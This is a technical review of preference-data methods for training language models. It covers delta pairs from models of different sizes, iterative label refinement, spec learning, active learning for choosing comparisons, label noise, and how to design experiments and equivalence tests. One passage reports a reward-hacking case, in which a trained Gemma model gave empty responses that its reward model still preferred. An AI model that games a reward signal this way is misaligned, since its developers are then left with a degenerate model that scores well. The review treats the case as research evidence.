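The main test concerned the preference data for Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model. Its developers collected responses from strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, to 271,000 prompts and had GPT-4o rate them at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model but used no judge. A small model wrote every chosen response, and the next smaller model in the same family wrote every rejected one. The table gives averages across 11 benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, coding, instruction following and other skills.

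| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Average of the 8B model after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Several strong models | 63.0 |

The best cheap dataset matched the original. The recipe also raised OLMo 2 7B's average score from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 using its developers' own preference data.

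The small Qwen model was weak on average but strong in mathematics. It scored 63.1 on the mathematics benchmark MATH, about twice the 8B model's 31.2. The 8B model reached 42.6 after training, but this gain may be ordinary learning from a better teacher. Other results fit the hypothesis more closely, because the 8B model improved on tests where it already outscored the smaller model. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, it rose from 71.3 to 78.6, while the Qwen model scored 64.0. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it rose from 76.0 to 81.5 with the Llama pairs, while the 3B Llama model scored 75.7.

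Geng and colleagues then built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate samples of the responses from 1 to 5. Results generally improved as the average gap between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Once the chosen responses were about as good as the 8B model's own, better ones added little. Training on two of the datasets, which paired the 72B model's responses with those of the 32B or 14B model, made the 8B model worse. During this training, the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell, an effect called likelihood displacement. This may have suppressed responses that were better than the 8B model's own.

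Ordering by model size also produces some wrong labels, because the smaller model sometimes writes the better response. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of pairs. If GPT-4o was always right, 19.5% of the size-based labels were wrong, and the 271,000 pairs carried as much information as about 101,000 clean ones. Replacing the size-based labels with GPT-4o's lowered the average only from 63.4 to 62.9. The experiment is good evidence that a cheaper ordering can replace expensive labels when pairs are plentiful, but it didn't test training on only a few thousand pairs.

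Nobody labelled these pairs, so their information about quality came from the models that wrote them. A 3B model is better than a 1.5B model from the same family because of how their developers trained them. The 8B model had also learned from human-written and GPT-4o responses before DPO began.

#### Why the difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Each model is a direction in a space with $d$ dimensions, and its accuracy depends only on $\alpha$, the cosine of the angle between its direction and the true one. A student with cosine $\alpha_0$ learns from two teachers with cosines $\alpha_c > \alpha_r$. Training makes the student more likely to give the stronger teacher's answer and less likely to give the weaker teacher's. When the teachers agree, the two effects cancel, so the student learns only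 from examples on which they disagree.

On average, each update moves the student along the difference between the two teachers' directions, $\theta_c - \theta_r$, where both have length 1. The part of this difference that points toward the truth is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive however poor both teachers are. The rest reflects the teachers' mistakes. Training helps if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 s,$$

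where $s$ measures how far the teachers' mistakes reinforce the student's own. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated mistakes are almost perpendicular, so $s$ is usually close to 0.

In one of the paper's examples, the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 70% and 60%. Their cosines are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, respectively, which makes the left side about 0.096. With 2,000 dimensions and unrelated mistakes, the right side is typically about 0.013 in size, so nearly any such pair of teachers would help. With 10 dimensions, it would typically be about 0.2, and the mistakes could easily outweigh the useful part.

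The improvement the theorem guarantees can be tiny. If the mistakes in this example are exactly perpendicular, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%. With further training, it would fall toward 57%, below both teachers, because the student's direction would approach the difference between the teachers' directions. The proof explains how two weak teachers can help a stronger student and why training has to stop in time, but not a gain of 6 points on language benchmarks.

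The argument also depends on marking the stronger teacher's answers as chosen. If the weaker teacher's answers were chosen instead, the useful part would change sign, and the student would on average move away from the truth.

### When the comparisons are unreliable too

In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) found that DPO can fail when a small model supervises a larger one. They fine-tuned a small model on correct solutions and had it write demonstrations for new prompts, many with mistakes. They also trained a classifier, based on the same small model, to pick the better of two responses. They then trained a larger model with supervised fine-tuning on the flawed demonstrations, followed by several rounds of DPO. In each round, the larger model wrote two responses per prompt and the classifier chose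 between them.

The four settings used supervisors with 2 or 7 billion parameters to train models with 7 or 70 billion. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries, and following instructions while refusing unsafe ones. Supervised fine-tuning worked fairly well, and the larger models made fewer mistakes than their training demonstrations contained. Applying DPO afterwards improved the models little or not at all, and sometimes made them worse.

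On the mathematics task, Ye and colleagues replaced the classifier with an oracle that compared each response with the correct answer. DPO now improved the model, even though the model had still started from flawed demonstrations. A small β, which allows large changes to the model, worked best with the oracle's comparisons but made the model worse with the classifier's, because DPO fitted the classifier's mistakes. A large β prevented this but kept the model too close to its starting point to unlearn the mistakes in the demonstrations.

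#### Refining the demonstrations

Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the same kind of comparison to correct the demonstrations instead of training the model directly:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tune a separate model on each half.
2. Have each model write new responses for the half it has not seen, so that it can't copy the mistakes it was trained on.
3. Compare each new response with the existing demonstration, and replace the demonstration if the new response wins. At most 15% of the dataset changes in a round, starting with the most confident comparisons.
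4. Fine-tune a fresh model on the updated dataset.

This beat DPO in all four settings. A wrong comparison puts one worse demonstration in the dataset, but the next model starts afresh and learns from all the demonstrations together, so it does not build on the previous model's mistakes. Replacing demonstrations without comparisons lowered performance, so the comparisons were still necessary.

Ye and colleagues repeated the test with people under time pressure. Workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and 30 seconds to a minute to make each comparison. Each method received 1,000 comparisons in each of two rounds. One worker explained "random forest", a machine-learning method, as an unmapped forest in nature, and another replaced this with the model's correct explanation. Refinement again improved the 70-billion-parameter model more than DPO did. DPO did help at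 first in this experiment, probably because people could still compare simple answers fairly well in the time allowed.

The correct solutions used to train the two small supervisors, the demonstration writer and the classifier, should also count. Much of the rest of the larger model's ability came from its pre-training, which is why it could outperform its demonstrations.

#### Why DPO worked in one case and failed in the other

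Geng and colleagues' delta experiments and Ye and colleagues' refinement experiments both trained models without stronger supervision, but they used different kinds of pairs. In the delta experiments, the two responses came from models of different sizes, and GPT-4o agreed with the size-based ranking about four times in five. In the refinement experiments, both responses came from the same model, so they were probably closer in quality, and a small classifier had to tell them apart. The classifier's mistakes were also likely to be systematic, since it shared the limitations of the model that wrote the demonstrations.

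The starting models also differed. The 8B model in the Tülu experiment had already been trained on good demonstrations and needed only further improvement, while the models in the refinement experiments had to unlearn mistakes. The oracle test suggests that the comparisons mattered more than the starting model, because DPO helped even a badly trained model once the responses were ranked correctly. Reversing the pairs in the delta experiments made the model worse, which is consistent with this. Weak responses seem to do little harm if they are mostly ranked correctly, but unreliable rankings can cancel the benefit of DPO.

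*Spread Preference Annotation* seems to be an exception, since it also compared two responses from the same model without a stronger judge. However, its seed labels came from GPT-4, and its largest gains were on a benchmark that rewards style as well as correctness, whereas a change in style can't correct a wrong answer to a mathematics problem.

### Writing the preferences down

With only 10 to 50 preference pairs, a developer can skip training and have a language model describe the preferences in words. In *Towards Spec Learning*, Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026) give the pairs to a model that proposes general rules, for example about what the chosen responses do that the rejected ones don't. Their procedure merges similar rules, tests them on held-out pairs, and ranks them by how often they apply and how well they predict the labels. Another model turns the best rules into a specification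 of 150 to 300 words. A count of the labels this method needs should include those for the held-out pairs.

The specification guides the model at inference, as an instruction placed before every query, without changing the model's weights. This avoids training but makes each input longer, and the model may not follow every rule.

Krishnan and colleagues compared specifications derived from 20 preference pairs against DPO trained on 1,000 pairs (900 for Truthy-DPO), using Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct for both. The table gives the share of test prompts on which a judge model, GLM-5.1, preferred the first option.

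| Dataset | Specification over DPO | Specification over unchanged model | DPO over unchanged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-Exchange (technical questions) | 83% | 66% | 71% |
| Code-Pref (correct code) | 82% | 71% | 67% |
| Truthy-DPO (factual humility) | 80% | 64% | 61% |
| Math-DPO (mathematics) | 75% | 78% | 79% |
| Code-Security (secure code) | 73% | 73% | 68% |
| PsyCoPref (therapy responses) | 71% | 84% | 81% |
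| HH-Helpful (general requests) | 58% | 55% | 70% |
| Average | 75% | 70% | 71% |

The specifications won 75% of the direct comparisons with DPO, but the two methods did equally well on average when each was compared with the unchanged model. The direct comparisons may therefore exaggerate the specifications' advantage, though matching DPO with a fiftieth of the labels would still save a lot of labeling.

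The choice of judge also affects the result. On HH-Helpful, the specification beat DPO 58% of the time when GLM-5.1 was the judge but only 29% of the time when a Gemma model was, with the same number of pairs and the same rule-writing model. In a check against known labels on three datasets, GLM-5.1 was right 60 to 70% of the time. It gave no usable verdict on about 70% of the PsyCoPref comparisons. The figures in the table are for the best of three rule-writing models on each dataset, though the choice of model made little difference to the average.

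In Krishnan and colleagues' test with 10 to 50 pairs, more pairs did not reliably help. Their text gives average win rates over DPO of 66.4% with 10 pairs and 69.8% with 20, but their table gives 63.9% and 65.0%. The figures in the text match the average of five datasets, while the table covers all seven, including HH-Helpful, where the specifications did badly with this judge. Results on individual datasets varied widely. On Truthy-DPO, the win rate was 93% with 20 pairs, 27% with 30 and 75% with 40, so the apparent peak at 20 pairs may be chance.

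The models may have already learned most of these preferences. On held-out pairs, a judge that had not seen the rules picked the labelled response 98% of the time on Code-Pref and 92% on PsyCoPref. The rules raised these figures only to 98.7% and 96%. They helped more on Code-Security, where accuracy rose from 45% to 67%, which suggests that the pairs supplied criteria the judge would not otherwise have applied. A useful control would be a specification written from the same brief instruction but without any pairs. If it also beat DPO on Code-Pref, the 20 labels would explain little of the improvement over DPO.

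## Does choosing which responses to compare cut the labels needed?

In active learning, a developer chooses which pairs of responses to have labelled by how much the model would learn from each label. Because this happens before labelling, it can reduce the number of labels a developer buys, unlike filters such as BeeS, which score pairs that are already labelled. In a Google DeepMind experiment, a method that used active learning needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the results of 200,000 labels without it. The method also changed which model's responses were compared and how often the model learned from the labels, so active learning was not the only cause of the reduction.

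### Why some pairs teach more than others

Asghari and colleagues give an example in which the prompt asks whether a comment about water in food is positive or negative. One pair of the model's responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A label on that pair can show little more than which wording the annotator prefers. Another pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", where a label shows which answer the annotator accepts.

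To find useful pairs automatically, researchers train an ensemble, a set of reward models that fit the same labels but start from different random weights. The models agree when the existing labels already determine which response is better and often disagree when the labels don't, in which case a new label is evidence against some of the models.

A predicted preference close to 50% is not enough to identify such a pair. The table shows three invented cases.

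| Predicted chance that response A wins | Average | Variance | Expected information from one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model predicts 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 bits |
| Half predict 90%, half predict 10% | 50% | 0.16 | 0.53 bits |
| Every model predicts 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 bits |

When every model predicts 50%, they all expect a near-tie, and neither label would favour one model over another. When half predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is the same but the label helps to show which half is right. The last column uses a formula known as BALD, which Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, apply to preference pairs:

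$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k).$$

$K$ is the number of models, $p_k$ is the prediction of model $k$, $\bar p$ is the average prediction, and $H$ is the entropy of a two-way outcome, which is highest at 50%. BALD subtracts aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from a real near-tie, leaving epistemic uncertainty, which more labels could remove.

Collecting labels in batches can waste some of them, because the highest-scoring pairs in a batch may be so similar that the first few labels make the rest redundant. Melo and colleagues think this partly explains why an earlier attempt by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving did no better than random selection. Their own method, BAL-PM, adds a bonus for prompts unlike those already chosen.

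### Why labels on the current model's responses help

Choosing which responses to compare is separate from choosing which model writes them. In offline training, all the labelled responses come from the model as it was at the start. As the model improves, it writes responses unlike most of the labelled ones, and the reward model has to extrapolate to score them.

Suppose the old model's rewards follow a normal distribution and training has raised the average by two standard deviations. Only about 2% of the old responses are at least as good as the new model's average. If the old responses were paired at random, about 1 in 1,900 pairs compares two responses that good. The other labels mostly teach the new model to avoid responses it already rarely writes.

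Labels on the current model's responses cover the kinds of responses it now produces. If the reward model overrates some kind of response, the language model will start to produce more of that kind, and new labels can then correct the mistake. With a fixed dataset, the mistake remains, and training can push the language model further toward the overrated responses.

### The Google DeepMind algorithm step by step

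Asghari and colleagues combined both ideas. They started with 200,000 prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science, and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had no preference training. They simulated the annotators with a much larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. For each pair, it calculated the Bradley–Terry probability that one response would be preferred, and drew the label at random with that probability.

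Their best algorithm, information-directed exploration, repeats these steps for every batch of 64 prompts:

1. The current language model writes 16 responses to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs.
2. An ensemble of 100 reward heads predicts the preference for every pair. A head is a small network that turns the main model's internal representation of a response into a score.
3. The algorithm selects the pair whose predicted preference varies most across the heads, and the simulator labels it.
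4. The new labels update the reward model and the heads.
5. The updated reward model then trains the language model, which writes the next batch of responses.

Each head adds the outputs of two small networks to a shared reward estimate. One network learns from the labels, and the other has fixed random weights, so the heads start with different predictions. Because the heads share one large model, the ensemble adds less than 5% to the number of parameters.

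The language model learns from pairs of its own responses. For a response $y$, the algorithm changes the weights in proportion to

$$\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2} + c\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where $p$ is the predicted chance that $y$ beats the other response, and $c$ is a small positive constant that Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. A penalty also keeps the model close to a moving average of its own recent weights.

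Without the nudge, online training improved the model for a while, then performance collapsed. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but gave worse results than the nudge. The formula suggests why the nudge may help. Each pair appears in both orders, so if $c$ were 0, one response would be pushed down exactly as strongly as the other was pushed up. Pushing a response down doesn't control what becomes more likely instead, which could be nonsense. A positive $c$ makes the upward push stronger than the downward one, which favors responses the model has written.

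### What caused the tenfold gain

The experiment compared four variants, with about the same number of parameters in each.

| Variant | Who writes the responses | Which pair gets a label | When the models learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | A random pair | Once, after all the labels |
| Periodic | The most recently trained model | A random pair | From scratch after every 25,600 labels |
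| Online | The current model | A random pair from 16 responses | After every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | The current model | The pair with the greatest variance, from 16 responses | After every 64 labels |

The periodic and online variants did much better than offline training, and information-directed exploration did best. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000, a measured gain of more than tenfold. Asghari and colleagues put the gains in earlier work on active exploration at two- to fivefold.

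The tenfold figure compares the best variant with the offline one, so it reflects more than the choice of pairs. Comparing the online and information-directed variants measures the effect of that choice, because both start from 16 responses by the current model and differ mainly in which two they send for labelling. The information-directed variant also has a larger reward head, but a larger head did not help the other variants. The periodic variant gives the most direct evidence that newer responses help, because it is otherwise much the same as offline training. The online variant is less direct evidence because it also adds the nudge and trains the language model on its highest- and lowest-scoring responses.

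The paper also projects a 1,000-fold gain at one million labels, meaning the offline baseline would need a billion labels to match it. This projection is extrapolated from fitted curves, as the experiment had only 200,000 training prompts.

#### How far the result might carry over

All these results come from one model and one internal collection of prompts. Asghari and colleagues developed the four variants by trial and error and say they don't give enough detail for others to reproduce the results. They also used the simulator's judgments on 1,000 further prompts to choose settings, and the label counts don't include those judgments.

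The simulated labels include errors on near-ties, but no random flips, fatigue or disagreement between people. Random flips would not necessarily reduce the gain, because at a flip rate of 0.25 both methods would need about four times as many labels and the ratio between them would stay the same. The gain would shrink if people made more mistakes on the pairs the algorithm selects than on randomly chosen ones.

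Asghari and colleagues' simulator both supplied the labels and judged the results, so a high win rate could partly reflect the simulator's quirks. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. By step 500, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with labels from a public safety reward model gave an empty response to all 16 sampled prompts. The reward model still preferred it to the starting model more than 70% of the time. The responses Asghari and colleagues print are coherent, and their simulator is far larger than the model trained on its labels, but a separate judge would have made the result more convincing.

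The method also needs more computation. For each label, the language model writes 16 responses to the labelled prompt and 16 more to another prompt for its own training. Real annotators would also have to finish each batch before the next round could begin. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds, so if each batch took an hour, labelling would take 13 days of continuous work. With offline labelling, many people can label the whole dataset at once.

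### When the most uncertain pair is a poor choice

ActiveUltraFeedback (Melikidze et al.) tests rules for choosing which responses to compare. Thirty models other than the one being trained answer each UltraFeedback prompt, a rule picks two of the responses, and a language model judges them. Most of the active rules rely on an ensemble trained on the labels collected so far.

The table shows how much each dataset improved an 8-billion-parameter model. The DPO column gives the average improvement on four benchmarks, and the last column gives a reward model's improvement on RewardBench 2. Both use a scale from 0 to 1. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for DPO and 0.02 for reward models as too small to be meaningful.

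| Selection rule | Pair it selects | DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain preference | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that might each be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | One response that might be the best and one that might be the worst | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible difference in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
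| DeltaQwen | Always a 32B Qwen model's response over a 0.6B model's | +0.137 | +0.100 |

InfoMax is the closest to the rule in the DeepMind algorithm, but it did worse than random selection for DPO. For reward models, it beat random selection by less than the 0.02 threshold. DRTS and DeltaUCB, which Melikidze and colleagues designed, did well on both measures. They select pairs with a large estimated difference in quality, taking into account the uncertainty of the estimate.

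The two experiments use labelled pairs differently, which may explain why their results on uncertain pairs differ. In DPO, the language model trains directly on the labelled pair. If the two responses are about equally good, the model learns little from preferring one to the other, even if the label was hard to predict. In the DeepMind algorithm, the label trains the reward model. The simulator labelled only a quarter of the language model's training pairs, and the rest combine responses with high and low predicted rewards. The labels can therefore go to uncertain pairs while the language model trains mostly on clear-cut ones. Asghari and colleagues also tried online training without a reward model and found it was not competitive.

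DeltaQwen had the best DPO result, although it needs no labels. It uses the same idea as Geng and colleagues' delta experiments. So for DPO on common topics, a developer may not need active learning or even a judge. But DeltaQwen's lead came mostly from AlpacaEval 2, a reward model trained on its pairs was much worse than one trained on random pairs, and its advantage disappeared with the IPO and SimPO losses. Random selection did very well with those losses, but only with large datasets.

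### Choosing which prompts need a label

A reward model that is confident about a comparison could label it without an annotator. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses this idea to decide which prompts to send to the annotator. The language model writes 20 responses to each prompt, and each of 20 reward heads picks the best one. If the heads' choices differ widely, the annotator labels a pair whose outcome is uncertain. If they mostly agree, the ensemble of heads labels the pair on which it is most confident. The language model trains on both kinds of label, but the ensemble trains only on the annotator's, so it doesn't learn from its own mistakes.

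Singhal and colleagues used UltraFeedback prompts and took the labels from a public reward model. The baselines were online DPO, which labels a random pair for every prompt, and two active exploration methods, COPO and SEA. SEA also creates some of its own labels, but does not use disagreement to choose which prompts to label. The table gives final length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the number of reward-model labels in brackets.

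| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.1% | 10.1% | 29.7% |
| Online DPO | 8.8% (64,000) | 12.9% (64,000) | 40.5% (38,400) |
| COPO | 11.1% (64,000) | 12.5% (64,000) | 38.9% (38,400) |
| SEA | 11.5% (45,300) | 14.2% (45,300) | 44.4% (27,300) |
| AERO | 11.7% (27,300) | 15.3% (31,500) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO did at least as well as SEA with 30 to 40% fewer labels. With the 8B model, AERO scored 40.6% after 6,600 labels, while online DPO needed 38,400, nearly six times as many, to score about the same. SEA reached the same score with 9,300, so most of the saving over online DPO doesn't depend on AERO's way of choosing prompts. The 8B results come from single runs.

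To check whether the choice of prompts mattered, Singhal and colleagues also picked the same share of prompts at random for labelling. On Llama 3.2 1B, AERO had a higher average win rate than random selection at every label budget they compared. In a separate check, AERO's own labels matched the paid annotator's on 76.4% of 6,381 pairs.

AERO needed fewer labels than online DPO but more computing. Over three runs with the 1B model, AERO used about 160 GPU-hours and 81,800 labels, while online DPO used about 67 GPU-hours and 192,000 labels. Each extra GPU-hour therefore saved roughly 1,200 labels, which would cost about $800 from human labelers at $0.67 each but only $12 from a machine judge at $0.01 each.

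The improvement also depended on the test. On Arena-Hard, the 8B model's style-controlled win rate was 17.2% after AERO, 17.7% after online DPO and 17.0% before any preference training. These differences are well within the margin of error. The models trained with SEA and COPO both scored slightly lower than the model before preference training.

#### When random pairs did as well

Oh and colleagues compared random selection with an active method in online DPO, using several judges and four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The active method picks the prompts on which the model's responses are most unpredictable, then the response pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. It did not consistently beat random selection, and each round of labelling and training took about 20 times as long.

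Active selection sometimes did clearly worse than random selection. When GPT-5 mini judged harmlessness, Qwen 3 1.7B had a win rate of 85% with random pairs and 66% with actively selected ones. Active selection did help Gemma 2B when the judge was a weaker reward model. Random selection lowered Gemma 2B's accuracy on standard benchmarks by 10 to 12 points on average, because some runs collapsed, while active selection barely changed it.

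Oh and colleagues suggest that the current model's responses are already informative enough for random pairs to work well. Their result doesn't contradict AERO's, because the active method they tested has no ensemble. A large implicit margin means the model already strongly favors one response, so the method may use labels on pairs the model could already rank correctly. The result does show that a new selection method needs to beat random pairs from the same model, not only an offline baseline.

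### Do people label the selected pairs less reliably?

Pairs that a model is uncertain about can also be hard for people to judge. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* notes that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement, so errors are not spread evenly across a dataset. If an algorithm favours such prompts, its labels will be noisier than average. If people reverse 20% of labels on random pairs and 35% on selected ones, then by the exchange rate for random flips, each label on a selected pair keeps 9% of its information, compared with 36% for a random pair. A selected pair would have to be four times as informative before noise to be as useful as a random one.

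An ensemble avoids some of this problem by separating near-ties from pairs on which its models disagree. AERO also discards a pair if the heads' predictions are, on average, too close to 50% (roughly between 29% and 71%). Turning this filter off made little difference, but the labels came from a reward model that always gave the same pair the same label, so near-ties had no extra noise to filter out. Singhal and colleagues list the lack of noisy or human feedback as a limitation.

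Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that near-ties are the pairs most worth labelling. Their aim is a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, so what matters is whether the sign of a margin is still in doubt. They score each pair by

$$D - |\hat m|,$$

where $\hat m$ is the estimated margin and $D$ is the uncertainty on either side of it. A margin of 3 ± 2 is imprecise, but the better response is already clear, so the score is −1. A margin of 0.2 ± 0.5 is more precise, but could have either sign, and scores 0.3. Methods that only reduce overall uncertainty would label the pair with the margin of 3 ± 2.

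Zhao and Jun's proof shows how many labels choosing the comparisons can save. Suppose there are $d$ unrelated questions, one with a small margin $\delta$ and the others with a margin of 1. A standard method spreads its labels almost evenly and needs on the order of $d/\delta^2$ of them. Their method stops collecting labels on the easy questions once the answers are clear, and needs about $d + 1/\delta^2$, ignoring logarithms.

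Settling a near-tie still takes many labels. If the margin is 0.1, the better response wins 52.5% of labels, and its lead takes about 1,600 labels to reach two standard errors. If the margin is 1, about 15 are enough. A developer who needs every ranking to be right may have to collect all 1,600 labels, but one who wants better responses can usually ignore the near-tie, since the slightly worse response is almost as good. The case for AERO's filter is therefore stronger in language-model training than in Zhao and Jun's ranking problem.

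#### Tests with human labels

Melo and colleagues tested BAL-PM, an algorithm that selects which pairs of responses to label, on two sets of human comparisons of summaries, one for Reddit posts and one for news articles. The algorithm chose from existing pairs and saw each human label only after selecting the pair. It needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on the Reddit data and 68% fewer on the news data. The experiment trained models to predict preferences, so it doesn't show whether a language model would improve as much.

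Zhao and Jun used the original labels of Anthropic-HH, a much noisier dataset. They kept a small Gemma model fixed and trained only a linear reward head on its representations, adding 50 labels at a time. Averaged over 50 runs, the head predicted held-out labels more accurately when their rule chose the pairs than when random selection or any of four other active methods did. Choosing the pairs with the smallest estimated margins worked poorly at first, when the estimates were unreliable, but later came close to matching their rule. With their rule, the head also picked better responses from sets of eight, as scored by two public reward models, although some of the differences could be due to chance. Favoring undecided pairs can therefore help even when many labels are wrong.

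Results from robotics are less encouraging. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used 68 comparisons to train small reward models that judge simulated movements. Choosing pairs by expected information beat random selection for every algorithm when the labels were synthetic, with 5 to 15% of them wrong, but for none when the labels came from crowdworkers. The paper suggests that the crowdworkers wanted different things, which a model of a single set of preferences would represent poorly. An algorithm could then keep selecting a pair because people disagree about it, even though more labels would never produce one correct answer.

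All three tests used labels that people had given before the algorithm chose any comparisons. In a live project, annotators would see mostly difficult comparisons and might make more mistakes than they did on the original mixture. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes methods that choose the annotator together with the pair, because the value of a label depends on who gives it. A developer could use these methods to send difficult comparisons to the most reliable annotators, but would first need enough labels from each person to tell who is reliable.

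## How should a result be tested across model sizes and benchmarks?

Researchers have measured most of the reported savings from filters, corrected losses and active learning on a few small models and one main benchmark, often with a single training run per setting. These results are not enough to show whether a small, noisy dataset can replace a large, clean one. To test that, researchers need to vary the number of pairs and the flip rate together, repeat the training, and state in advance how close two results must be to count as the same.

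### Crossing dataset size with flip rate

Researchers can run the test by having a gold reward model label a large set of pairs, so the flip rate starts at zero. They then draw subsets of several sizes, reverse a known share of the labels, and train the same model on every combination of subset size and flip rate. The table gives the effective sample size, in clean pairs, for one choice of sizes and flip rates.

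| Pairs | ε = 0 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.375 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 1,250 | 610 | 310 | 80 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 2,450 | 1,250 | 310 |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 9,800 | 5,000 | 1,250 |
| 80,000 | 80,000 | 39,200 | 20,000 | 5,000 |

With these values, several combinations should have the same effective size, such as 5,000 clean pairs, 20,000 pairs with a flip rate of 0.25, and 80,000 pairs with a flip rate of 0.375. If models trained on these three datasets do equally well, the exchange rate for random flips works for DPO. If the noisier datasets give worse models, wrong labels do more harm than the lost information explains.

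A study might find that a model trained on 5,000 preference pairs with a flip rate of 0.25 matches one trained on 80,000 clean pairs. Additional runs can help explain why. If 5,000 clean pairs also give the same result, the learning curve had already flattened by that point, which would hide much of the effect of noise. If the model does just as well before any preference training, the benchmark can't detect the effect of the training. If the 5,000 pairs were chosen by a filter, comparing them with 5,000 random pairs that have the same noise rate as the data before filtering shows how much the filter contributed.

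Randomly flipped labels are among the easier kinds of noise to tolerate because they average out. A second set of runs should therefore flip labels in a way that depends on the responses, for instance by favouring the longer response.

Each combination also needs several runs, because results vary with the random seed (which sets details such as the order of the data) and with the pairs that happen to be in the subset. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared two seeds for each of two language-model designs and found a "significant" difference in loss between the seeds for one design. The usual confidence interval doesn't account for this variation because it covers only the choice of test items. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) compared two ways of compressing a model. In 5 of 8 comparisons, changing only the random sample of calibration text that both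 methods used reversed which one scored higher.

Four dataset sizes, four flip rates, three model sizes and three seeds make 144 runs. If each seed comes with a new subset and new flips, the spread between runs reflects all three sources of chance without requiring more runs. Deng and colleagues needed 36 GPU-hours to train an 8-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback. If training time grows in proportion to the number of pairs and parameters, the whole grid would take about 1,100 GPU-hours for models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Three-quarters of that would go to the runs with 80,000 pairs. Extra seeds for the small datasets take little compute, and the choice of pairs matters most in those datasets.

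### Equal epochs are not equal training

Studies of filtering often train on the subset and the full dataset for the same number of epochs, or passes over the data, so the model trained on the full dataset gets many more updates. With 64 pairs per update, two epochs take about 190 updates on 6,000 pairs and about 1,900 on 60,000. If the subset produces the better model, its pairs may be better, or the longer run may have continued past its best point.

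Deng and colleagues found that training length can matter a lot at a low β of 0.01. When they trained Mistral 7B for two epochs on 6,000 selected pairs, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −400 to −1,400, and that of the rejected ones fell from −600 to −4,600. Some of the model's responses also became garbled. Stopping after one epoch, or lowering the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁷, avoided the problem.

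If both datasets get the same number of updates, the subset needs 20 epochs, which is enough for a model to memorise many of its wrong labels. It is fairer to save copies of the model throughout each run, choose the best copy on separate validation prompts, and report how many updates that copy had received.

The saved copies of the full-data run also provide a control without extra training. After 190 updates, the model has seen about 12,000 different pairs once, which is as much training as two epochs on 6,000. If this copy does as well as the model trained on the filtered subset, the subset's advantage probably came from stopping early. The match is imperfect because most schedules lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and the full-data run would still be near its peak rate at that point.

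### Showing that two results are the same

Suppose a model trained on 5,000 noisy pairs wins 47% of 200 comparisons with a model trained on 80,000 clean ones. The difference from 50% is not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that the models are equally good, because a test this small would often miss a real gap of 5 points. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original. None came with a limit, set in advance, on how large a difference would still count as equivalent, or with the answers to individual questions on the tasks concerned.

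An equivalence test checks whether the difference between two models is small enough to be unimportant. The researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference, and call the models equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin in both directions. Statisticians call this "two one-sided tests" because one test rules out that the new model is worse by at least the margin and the other rules out that it is better by at least the margin, each at the 5% level.

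Two models can differ detectably and still count as equivalent if the difference is small enough. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), listeners rated the audio settings chosen by a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by GPT-4o mini. The equivalence margin was 0.25 points on a five-point scale, and the interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229. This interval excludes zero, so the difference is detectable, but it lies within the margin, so the models are equivalent by that standard.

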